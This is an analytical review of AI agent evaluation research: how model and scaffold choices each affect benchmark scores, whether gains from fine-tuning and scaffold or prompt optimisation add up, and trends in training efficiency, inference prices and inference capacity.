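On public leaderboards, teams choose their models and scaffolds together, so a scaffold's estimated effect partly reflects the skill and budget of the team behind it. Researchers can avoid this by running every combination themselves. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on the 642 coding tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) used the Corral framework to run three models in two scaffolds on problems from eight scientific fields.

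| Study | What the shares divide | Model | Scaffold | Pair | Largest other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average scores | 58% | 12% | 12% | Repeated runs, 18% |
| Dan and colleagues | Single pass-or-fail results | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% | Task, 31.7%; variation by task and run, 65.0% |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Variance that a statistical model explains | 41.4% (reasoning ability) | 1.5% | – | Field and scope of the problem, 30.1% |

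The scaffold's share of 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 and Bulut's 14% are percentages of different totals. Bulut's total leaves out task difficulty and the luck of individual attempts, which make up nearly 97% of the variance in single results on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Without them, the model accounts for 80% of the remaining variance on that benchmark, the scaffold for 9% and the particular pairing of the two for 11%, which is close to Bulut's shares.

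A share of accuracy also doesn't measure token use. The choice of scaffold could double Kimi K3's token use, but GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens per solved task in all three scaffolds, so this effect also depends on the model.

The Corral study's choice of models and scaffolds explains a good deal of its result. Its two scaffolds, ReAct and a standard tool-calling loop, differ little, while its models ranged from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that work on scaffolds alone can't repair the way agents reason about science, but two similar loops are limited evidence for that. In another experiment, they put steps from an earlier successful run into the agent's context. For routine work such as building a machine-learning model, one or two steps were enough to beat the normal score. In fields where the agent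 had to form and test hypotheses, only a nearly complete solution helped. What a scaffold puts in the context can therefore matter a good deal on some tasks.

Wang and colleagues' shares of variance are averages over four kinds of task, and the shares differ widely from one kind to another. For questions about long patient histories, the scaffold accounted for 25% of the variance and the pairing of model and scaffold for another 15%. For work with large sets of clinical data, where success was rare, differences between repeated runs of the same system accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model did. A study with only one run per pairing would have counted that variation as interaction.

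On tasks involving calculations and patient histories, Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds differed more in how often the agent answered than in how good its answers were. The share of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On questions that the model answered with every scaffold, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons.

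They also built a simple scaffold and removed one feature at a time, which gives a clearer example of interaction between model and scaffold. Without the planning tool, GPT-OSS-120B's success on browser tasks fell from 18% to about zero, and it stopped after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5. Qwen3.6-35B did equally well on those tasks with and without the tool. The tool's benefit thus depended on whether the model would keep working without a plan.

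### Large gaps and faulty grading

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has the largest gaps. Besides the two 34-point gaps on SWE-bench Verified Mini, Zhang and colleagues report a gap of nearly 48 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. These gaps compare a scaffold made for repairing code with one made for general use, so they partly measure how poorly the general scaffold suits code repair. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on that benchmark, and in 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing published research. The general scaffold cost less in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

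On web-browsing tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with BrowserUse, a browser-automation scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. They also report two systems whose accuracy differed by two points and whose costs differed ninefold ($171 and $1,577), but these systems used different models as well as different scaffolds.

At least one of the leaderboard's gaps was a grading error. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined a test in which agents change flight bookings for a simulated customer. Across nine models, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than a scaffold written for the test. The test graded a conversation only if it formally ended, and the Generalist often finished with a message that didn't trigger the ending. The test therefore graded 51% of the Generalist's conversations,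 compared with 98% of the specialised scaffold's, and recorded the rest as failures.

When Liu graded the missing conversations, the Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Much of the increase came from tasks that an agent can pass without changing the database. On tasks that required changing the database, the score rose from 28% to 33%. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error. It comes from the airline test's own rule for ending a conversation, so it doesn't explain the gaps in coding. Liu also found that the leaderboard had counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the recorded tokens in 70 of 134 runs. Such an error could change a cost ratio by a factor of two.

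In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,923 runs from the same leaderboard to see which rankings would hold up in a new test. They scored rankings from 0 (pure chance) to 1 (would always recur). Rankings of complete systems scored at least 0.935 on every benchmark. Rankings of the models alone, which would also have to hold with new scaffolds, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding any number of tasks would raise those scores by at most 0.10, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds.

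Hardy and colleagues also found that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without changing its total much. They estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. A user who can check solutions might therefore gain from trying several systems. On SWE-bench Verified, the best system solved 396 of the 500 tasks, while the top ten together solved 449. Some of that increase comes from having ten attempts instead of one.

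### Shares of variance and achievable gains

Zhang and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and leading models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters as much as the model or more. In their main example, SWE-bench Pro, six leading models spanned only 4.9 points in one standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving from that scaffold to Claude Code. This argument depends largely on comparing only similar models, which limits how much the choice of model can matter.

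Scaffolds' share of the variance can depend heavily on which models a study includes. Bulut's variances are 0.85 for scaffolds, 5.11 for models and 0.31 for pairs of the two, so scaffolds account for 14% of the total. If the models were more alike, with a variance of 0.25, the same scaffolds would account for 60%. In the medical experiment, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance on patient histories as changing the model when Wang and colleagues included all five models, and 1.45 times as much when they included only three.

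The choice of scaffolds matters in the same way. If every scaffold in a study lets the model run code, that feature adds nothing to the share credited to scaffolds, even though most coding tasks would be impossible without it. A new kind of scaffold could also fall well outside the range a study sampled.

Shares of variance also understate the smaller effect, because variance is based on squared differences. In the SWE-bench Verified results that cross models with scaffolds, the standard deviation is 2.26 logits for models and 0.92 for scaffolds. A typical difference between scaffolds is therefore about 41% as large as one between models, although the scaffold's share of variance is only 17% as large as the model's. A scaffold one standard deviation above average would raise a 50% success rate to about 71%. The best of ten scaffolds drawn from a normal distribution with this spread would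 raise it to about 80% on average. These figures may be too high, since teams with good scaffolds may also have used more attempts or done other work that the labels don't record.

The medical experiment, in which the scaffold's average share was 12%, includes a controlled example of a large gain. GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered 36% of questions about patient histories with the worst of the five scaffolds and 80% with the best.

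## Experiments that improve weights and scaffold together

Studies that cross many models with many scaffolds compare parts that different teams built separately. A researcher can test stacking more directly by starting from one model and one scaffold, improving each alone and then improving both. This gives four scores: the starting system (s₀₀), new weights only (s₁₀), a new scaffold only (s₀₁) and both (s₁₁). *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends making this comparison under matched conditions. If the gains add,

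s₁₁ = s₁₀ + s₀₁ − s₀₀.

Suppose a system starts at 20%, training alone raises it to 35%, and a new scaffold alone raises it to 30%. If the two gains added, the joint score would be 45%. A higher score is a surplus, meaning each improvement is worth more when the other is in place. A lower score is a shortfall, which usually means both improvements fix some of the same failures. A joint score of 40% would be a 5-point shortfall, even though it beats either method alone. Most papers on joint improvement emphasise that it beats the better single method, which is a much easier test to pass.

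### WHALE

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, alternated fine-tuning with Meta-Harness, the automatic scaffold search described earlier. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The model attempts each training question eight times with the current scaffold, and the researchers fine-tune it on the attempts that a checker accepts. This phase covers 0.6 of a pass through the training questions.
2. With the weights fixed, Claude Opus 4.7 writes three new scaffolds per round for six rounds. The small model tries each one on 256 tasks, and the best scaffold goes into the next cycle.

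The three domains were questions that need a document search, competition mathematics with a Python tool, and chess puzzles. The model was Qwen3.5-2B for the first two and Qwen3.5-4B for chess. Each single-method run got roughly as much training, or as much search, as WHALE used over all its cycles. WHALE therefore had both budgets, but scaffold search is cheap by comparison. On the search questions, 40 rounds of it took 30,720 rollouts, while training alone needed about 530,000 to reach its best score. (These counts leave out Claude's work.)

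Kim and colleagues plot the three starting scores without listing their values, but other numbers show roughly what two of them were. In mathematics, the starting agent never gave a final answer in the required form, so it scored 0%. In chess, 2,025 of its 2,048 attempts ran into the length limit, so it almost certainly scored no higher than 1.1%.

| Domain | Start | Scaffold search alone | Training alone | Expected if gains add | WHALE |
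|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Not listed | 38.3% | 38.3% | 76.6% minus the start | 48.3% |
| Mathematics | 0% | 0.4% | 15.4% | 15.8% | 24.8% |
| Chess | 0–1.1% | 19.8% | 22.2% | 40.9–42.0% | 29.8% |

WHALE beat the better single method by 7.67 to 10.05 points, but only mathematics shows a clear surplus, of about 9 points. Chess shows a shortfall of 11 or 12 points. The search questions would show a surplus only if the starting agent scored above 28.2%, which is unlikely because it would have had to get many answers from memory. The agent found a document containing the answer in 26.9% of attempts, and it can't have used more than about 57% of those documents correctly.

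The chess gains probably overlap because training and a scaffold instruction can each get the model to finish reasoning before it runs out of tokens. The scaffold that WHALE found includes an instruction to use at most three short lines of reasoning, and the average attempt fell from 8,112 tokens to 764.

In mathematics, changing the scaffold alone couldn't fix this problem. The untrained model hit the length limit in 96% of attempts regardless of the scaffold, and 60 rounds of search raised the share of attempts with a readable final answer from zero to only 0.63%. After one short phase of training, six rounds of search raised that share from 0.83% to 4.38%. One likely reason is that search can't distinguish good scaffolds from bad ones when nearly every attempt fails.

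One competition problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The original system failed all eight attempts, and the new one passed all eight. The original model reasoned in prose for 20,000 characters and never answered, while the trained model wrote a short program that counted the numbers. The new scaffold kept the same opening prompt, so the switch to code came from the new weights. But the scaffold also allowed seven turns instead of two and reminded the model to state its final answer.

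The mathematics surplus is less certain when gains are measured in odds. The test has 60 problems with eight attempts each, so the scaffold-only score of 0.4% is two correct answers out of 480. If the starting agent's true success rate was 0.1% rather than zero, the scaffold alone multiplied the odds of success by about four. Multiplying the trained model's odds by the same factor would predict a score of about 43%, far above WHALE's 24.8%. Each score is also the best that a run reached on the test, which inflates every method's result.

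### Effects of order and alternation

Kim and colleagues also tried finishing all the training before starting the scaffold search. This scored 43.0% on the search questions and 15.6% in mathematics, 5.32 and 9.16 points below WHALE. In mathematics, the long scaffold search added only 0.2 points to the trained model's test score, although the score on the tasks used in the search kept rising.

The fully trained model gained almost nothing from scaffold search, so training doesn't always make the search effective. The researchers' explanation is that long training fits the model too closely to the old scaffold, and long search fits the scaffold too closely to its 256 tasks. Alternating between short turns of training and search limits both problems.

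Very short turns can fail too. In mathematics, 0.2 of a training pass per cycle gave 28.3% with six rounds of search but 16.7% with two, because two rounds are too few to tell a good scaffold from a lucky one. The first schedule exceeded the 15.8% expected from adding the gains by 12.5 points, and the second by less than 1. How well two methods combine therefore depends partly on how researchers run them. A version that ended each phase when its training score stopped improving did best on the search questions, at 52.8%, and reached 26.5% in mathematics. With 60 mathematics problems, a gap of two or three points between schedules could easily be chance.

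Qi, He and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test in *VACE* because they list all four scores and chose their final systems on separate validation tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning and had another program revise its written skills and instructions. They tested it on OfficeQA, where the agent must answer questions from documents, and AutomationBench, which gives partial credit on office tasks.

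| Method | OfficeQA | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 32.1% | 50.3% |
| Scaffold revision alone | 35.3% | 61.6% |
| Training alone | 38.8% | 66.1% |
| Expected if gains add | 42.0% | 77.5% |
| All scaffold revision, then training | 40.7% | 65.4% |
| Alternation | 40.7% | 68.3% |
| Alternation with a check on each new scaffold | 45.3% | 75.2% |

The full method's gain is 3.3 points more than the sum of the separate gains on OfficeQA and 2.3 points less on AutomationBench. The AutomationBench shortfall nearly disappears on the logit scale, where adding the separate gains predicts 75.6%. The OfficeQA surplus amounts to fewer than four of the 109 test questions. These results are about what one would expect if the gains simply add.

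The check compares each proposed scaffold with the current one on the newly trained model, and keeps the new one only if it scores higher. Without the check, there is a shortfall on both benchmarks, and revising the scaffold before training did slightly worse on AutomationBench than training alone. Of 44 proposed scaffolds, 17 made the model perform worse. Ordinary alternation between scaffold revision and training adopted such proposals and then trained the model to work with them.

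### Earlier experiments with prompts

This line of work began with prompts, which are easier to search than whole scaffolds. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) introduced BetterTogether, which has a prompt step that chooses solved examples from the model's correct runs and a training step that fine-tunes the model on such runs. The tasks were HotpotQA, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and Iris, which asks for a flower's species from its measurements. Eight of the nine combinations of model and task have all four scores.

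| Model and task | Start | Prompts alone | Training alone | Expected | Training, then prompts | Prompts, then training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 17.2 | 33.8 | 22.9 | 39.5 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 46.4 | 40.7 | 46.8 | 48.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Iris | 26.0 | 57.3 | 29.3 | 60.6 | 66.7 | 30.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, HotpotQA | 13.2 | 33.3 | 12.2 | 32.3 | 34.2 | 32.7 |
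| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 24.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 31.6 | 46.9 | 34.8 | 50.1 | 43.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 72.7 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Iris | 48.0 | 79.3 | 37.3 | 68.6 | 78.7 | 44.0 |

When training was followed by prompt optimisation, the combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains in five cases and fell short of it in three. But training alone added only 0.4 points on average, so there was little room for the two gains to overlap. The largest excess, for Llama 3 on Iris, arose because training lowered the score and prompt optimisation then made up the loss. The combination still scored slightly below prompt optimisation alone.

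On Iris, optimising the prompts first and then fine-tuning lost most of the prompts' benefit. This may be because the fine-tuning data paired the model's successful answers with the plain prompt instead of the optimised one. Optimising the prompts again after fine-tuning recovered most of the loss. Some combination of the two methods was best for seven of the nine pairs, even compared with doing the same step twice.

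In *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models*, Bo, Li and colleagues (2025) describe MetaTuner, a system in which one network reads each question and produces both a prompt and a small adjustment to the weights of the model that will answer it. They tested two Qwen2.5 models on four sets of questions. MetaTuner beat every other method they tried, including four for optimising prompts and four for fine-tuning.

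With MetaTuner, the gains from prompting and fine-tuning still overlap heavily. On MATH, one model went from 18.4% to 32.7% with the best prompt method, 43.8% with the best fine-tuning method and 48.7% with MetaTuner, whereas adding the two separate gains would give 58.0%. MetaTuner falls clearly short of the additive prediction in seven of the eight comparisons, in both percentage points and logits, and matches it almost exactly in the eighth. The predictions are somewhat too high because they use the best of four prompt methods and the best of four fine-tuning methods, but this can't explain the larger gaps. On HotpotQA, for example, the other model scored 59% with MetaTuner, compared with a prediction of 88%.

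### Prompts that training makes redundant

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, alternated the prompt optimiser GEPA with reinforcement learning, mostly on Qwen3-8B. Their method, Fast-Slow Training, runs GEPA every six training steps and trains the model on a varied set of four or eight prompts at a time. They also tested the mmGRPO recipe of Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, which optimises the prompt once, fixes it and then trains the model. The CodeIO task is to give the output of a program, and the HoVer-hard task is to write a search query that will help to check a claim.

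| Task | Start | GEPA alone | Training alone | Expected if gains add | GEPA once, then training | Fast-Slow Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 22.8% | 30.2% | 41.4% | 48.8% | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| HoVer-hard | 2.6% | 10.1% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 19.3% | 22.9% |

GEPA improved the untrained model by more than 7 points on both HoVer-hard and CodeIO, but starting training from its prompt made almost no difference to the trained model's performance. The model apparently learned what was in the prompt during training anyway. Giving GEPA as much budget as Fast-Slow Training uses over a whole run didn't help either. Running GEPA after training added 2.9 points on HoVer-hard and about 1 on CodeIO, well below its gains on the untrained model.

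Fast-Slow Training did better than optimizing the prompt and the weights one after the other, in either order. Its gain was still 4 to 5 points smaller than the sum of the separate gains, and a shortfall remains when the scores are converted to logits. Part of its advantage comes from switching often between prompt and weight updates. On HoVer-hard, running GEPA every 48 steps instead of every 6 lowered the score from 22.9% to 20.4%.

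Testing jointly trained weights and prompts individually can give a very different picture of how their gains combine. In a separate evaluation on HoVer-hard, the jointly trained weights scored 11.6% with the original prompt, the new prompt scored 10.6% with the original weights, and the two together scored 21.2%. The starting score was about 2.6%, so adding the two gains predicts 19.6%, slightly below the combined score. But ordinary training produced weights that scored 16.4% without a special prompt. Using that score instead raises the prediction to 24.4%, about 3 points above the combined score.

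The sign changes because weights trained alongside a prompt come to depend on it for part of the task. On CodeIO, the jointly trained weights scored 43.1% with their prompt and 25.1% without it, while ordinary training alone reached 38.1%. Removing parts from a finished system shows how much they depend on each other, but forecasting what a second method will add to the first requires each method's score when run alone.

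Fast-Slow Training reached ordinary training's best score with 16% to 51% fewer rollouts in total, even though GEPA adds 18% to 48% to the rollouts in each step. It also changed the weights less. After ordinary training on mathematics, the model could hardly learn HoVer-hard, while the model from Fast-Slow Training learned it almost as well as an untrained one. Keeping task-specific advice in the prompt may therefore make the model easier to train on later tasks, even if the gains from the prompt and the weights overlap on the first task.

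Optimizing only prompts also allows fewer changes than optimizing the whole scaffold. When Kim and colleagues restricted WHALE's search to prompts, as an approximation of Fast-Slow Training, the restricted version scored 4.15 to 13.00 points lower. On the search questions, where a prompt can't make the search tool return more documents, it did worse than training alone.

### Small models and missing comparisons

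Several systems with good joint results lack one of the four scores. *Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) alternated scaffold repairs with fine-tuning on three mathematics competitions. Average accuracy was 58.5% after scaffold repairs alone, 73.5% after one joint round and 78.9% after two. The paper describes these gains as compounding, but the second round added only about a third as much as the first. It has no run with training alone, so fine-tuning could account for nearly all of the improvement.

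*HarnessX* (2026) has the same gap. Improving the weights and scaffold together gave a 41.7% success rate on GAIA, compared with 37.4% for improving the scaffold alone. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that SIA, another joint system, scored 70.1% on a legal benchmark, compared with 50.0% for its scaffold-only version. Both comparisons show that training improves results with a better scaffold, but not whether it helps more or less than it would have with the old one.

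Better starting models may gain more from fine-tuning. Malikussaid and Nuha (2025), in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap*, fine-tuned two Mistral models on chemistry. The share of proposed molecules that obeyed basic chemical rules rose from 45.7% to 73.2% for an ordinary model and from 50.6% to 97.4% for a reasoning model. If the gains from the better model and from fine-tuning had simply added together, the fine-tuned reasoning model would have reached 78.1%, about 19 points below its actual result. The reasoning model also had three times as many weights, which may explain some of the extra gain.

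None of these experiments trained a frontier model. Most of the models have between 2 and 9 billion weights, and the largest has 32 billion. On HoVer-hard, Tiwari and colleagues estimated Fast-Slow Training's advantage over ordinary training at 2.1 points with 8 billion weights and 2.4 with 32 billion, so it didn't shrink over that range. The tasks are narrow, and nearly all have answers that a program can check. The starting scaffolds were often crude. WHALE's search agent initially had only two turns and a single passage cut to 200 tokens, which left far more to fix than in a mature product.

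## Records of training efficiency and prices over time

The experiments on joint training used small models and narrow tasks. The record of released models includes frontier models and spans more than a decade, but developers didn't hold factors fixed between releases. A new model often has a better design, better data, more training compute and more post-training than the last one, so researchers have to separate the effects of these changes afterwards.

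### Two ways of estimating training efficiency

Both methods need three facts about each model: its release date, its training compute and some measure of its ability. Epoch AI calls the simpler method "lines on a graph". The researcher picks a level of ability, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. If the record was 10<sup>24</sup> operations one year and 10<sup>23</sup> the next, training efficiency grew tenfold. Few models set records at any one level, so a single pair can give an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency grew fivefold every month, it would grow by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, in a year.

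The other method fits an equation to all the models at once. In its simplest form,

ability = a × log₁₀(training compute) + b × year.

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability then falls by a factor of 10<sup>b/a</sup> each year. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points (a) and a year of better software adds 10 (b), the factor is 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3.2.

It is hard to estimate a and b separately because compute grows over time. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Suppose the best models gain 24 points a year. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, compute growth accounts for 14 of the 24 and software for the other 10, which gives the same factor of 3.2. If it adds only 10 points, compute growth accounts for 7 and software for 17, and the factor is 50.

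Models of different sizes from the same year can help estimate the slope, but only if their developers had equally good software. The equation overstates the effect of compute if the biggest spenders also have the best methods, and understates it if more efficient labs use less compute. Parker Whitfill has argued that differences between labs could make the true growth rate as little as one-ninth of one well-known estimate, and Epoch AI accepts that this may be a serious problem.

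That estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and tests on a single scale, so models can be compared even if they have no tests in common. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, fits trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025. The table also includes an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) and a best guess by Anson Ho, both from Epoch AI's review of the evidence.

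| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (pre-training only) | Equation and lines on a graph | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Equation | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main approach | Equation | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| The same, simpler regression | Equation | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
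| The same, direct observation | Lines on a graph | 10 | 2 to 400 (range of results) |
| MIRI, measured | Lines on a graph | 16 (median) or about 60 (weighted average) | – |
| MIRI, expected for the next year | Judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI's best guess (all training) | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The first row's interval was much narrower in the original paper, where halving times of 5 to 14 months correspond to gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. A recalculation with updated data widened it to between 1.5 and 64 times. The rows are also not fully independent, because Ho worked on the first estimate, the *Rosetta Stone* and the best guess, and Scher used Epoch AI's figures for training compute.

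The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers pre-training up to 2023, while Scher's covers the following two years and includes post-training. Trend lines also measure catch-up, meaning how much less compute it takes over time to reproduce an existing ability. A developer who is catching up can train on the leader's outputs, which the leader couldn't do. Some developers also tune their models for the benchmarks. Ho thinks this inflates the estimates only slightly, because some of what the models learn carries over to other tasks.

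Ho's guess of 10 times a year dates from February 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, has no newer estimate. One cross-check gives a lower figure of 2 to 5 times a year, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scored much higher on MMLU. On the other hand, progress at the frontier has sped up. Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The evidence supports a rate of several times a year, but not a much more exact figure.

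### What the training gains consist of

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and computes attention differently, but Ho doubts that such changes could explain a factor of a million.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to itemise a smaller case. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Nanochat, a small model whose training Andrej Karpathy has documented, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The post suggests this breakdown of the roughly 600-fold saving:

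| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code and settings tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

The hardware factor follows from a measured trend, but the rest of the split is a guess. If the split is right, software contributed a factor of 100 over seven years, or 1.9 per year. That is well below most of the estimates in the first table, though this figure is for a very small model.

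Data is the largest item. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, while nanochat is trained on a filtered collection of educational pages. Developers in general have moved from raw web text to text that they have filtered, commissioned from experts or generated with other models. In Epoch AI's review, Ho says that better data and a few changes that help more in larger training runs are both important, but isn't sure that either can account for the measured rates. As evidence for data, Ho notes that Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Few studies have measured the effect of better data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites one large comparison that reported a tenfold gain for its own dataset, but most of the older web datasets in it were within a factor of 3 of one another. Data aimed at particular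 tasks may also improve benchmark scores more than general word prediction, which would help to explain why estimates from benchmarks are higher.

Tuning for particular hardware can only raise efficiency so far, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a stored weight can't take up less than one bit. Engineers can gain a lot on a careless first version but much less later, so this work alone can't keep multiplying efficiency by the same factor every year.

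### Gains that grow with compute

Learning algorithms are easier to test directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained language models with 1.6 to 29 million weights and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model encodes word positions. Most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7 times, but the changes together gave 7.9 times. On a logarithmic scale, where gains add rather than multiply, that is about two-thirds of the predicted gain, so even improvements within pre-training overlap substantially.

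The 7.9 figure is the gain from replacing an LSTM with a modern Transformer in training runs of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations. The gain rises to 29 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations. Both figures are from the paper's revised version (the first version had 6.3 and 26). The gap between an early-style Transformer and a modern one, which reflects changes since 2017, stayed nearly constant as training runs grew.

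A second change that matters more in larger runs is the switch from the Kaplan scaling law of 2020 to the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022. The Kaplan law implied that developers should put most of any extra compute into a bigger model, whereas the Chinchilla law implies that they should increase the model's size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. The two laws give nearly the same split for small compute budgets and increasingly different ones as budgets grow.

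The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, where they put the trend for notable models in 2023.

| Change since the LSTM | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose gain doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

Ho and colleagues' method gives a gain of about 22,000-fold for the same period, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens could account for some of it. Over 11 years, the two totals correspond to similar annual gains of 2.1 and 2.5 times.

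The figure of 352 comes from a very long extrapolation, since the LSTM runs all used less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level. Over that distance, an error of 0.1 in the exponent for the gain's growth would change the result by a factor of 3. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that the gain grows with scale is therefore much more certain than the figure of 352.

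Part of the measured software gain would disappear if compute stopped growing, so software and compute gains do not stack independently. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the same innovations together improve efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives chips in ten years. The remaining factor of about 170 appears only in larger runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example in which Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A developer who switched to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards only bought more chips would show a tenfold software gain over seven years, or nearly 40% a year.

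Multiplying compute by efficiency still describes such a history correctly, but it is a mistake to project the efficiency part forward on its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this objection to the usual equation, in which ability is the product of algorithms and training compute. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise ability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them.

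The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. In a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers.

Growing compute can't be the whole explanation, though. Ho notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 even though training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains the improvement more easily.

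### Falling prices for a fixed ability

Providers publish their prices but often keep their training compute secret, so the record of prices is more complete. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA-diamond for about 30 cents a question. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

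The price in that example fell faster than average because prices fall fastest for new abilities. They fall by a factor of 75 a year at first and 4.7 a year two years later, possibly because a developer can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

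Falling prices can therefore reflect more than gains in efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then used only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 a year, which they attributed to better algorithms.

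*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in prices, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Following each model's own price, as statistical agencies do for software, gives a decline of about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusting for quality gives a decline by a factor of 2.1 a year. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes this rate by a factor of 1.6 but barely changes the ranking of models. Roodman's factor of 13 is probably larger because it tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including the many models that stay on sale after cheaper ones appear.

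Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. A buyer who moves to each new reasoning model may therefore save nothing, while one who always uses the cheapest model at a fixed level of ability saves a lot.

### Capacity to run agents

Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power of its AI chips grew 2.6 times. The estimate, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dates to November 2026, combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs models. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times (4.6 ÷ 2.6) as much agent work as a year earlier.

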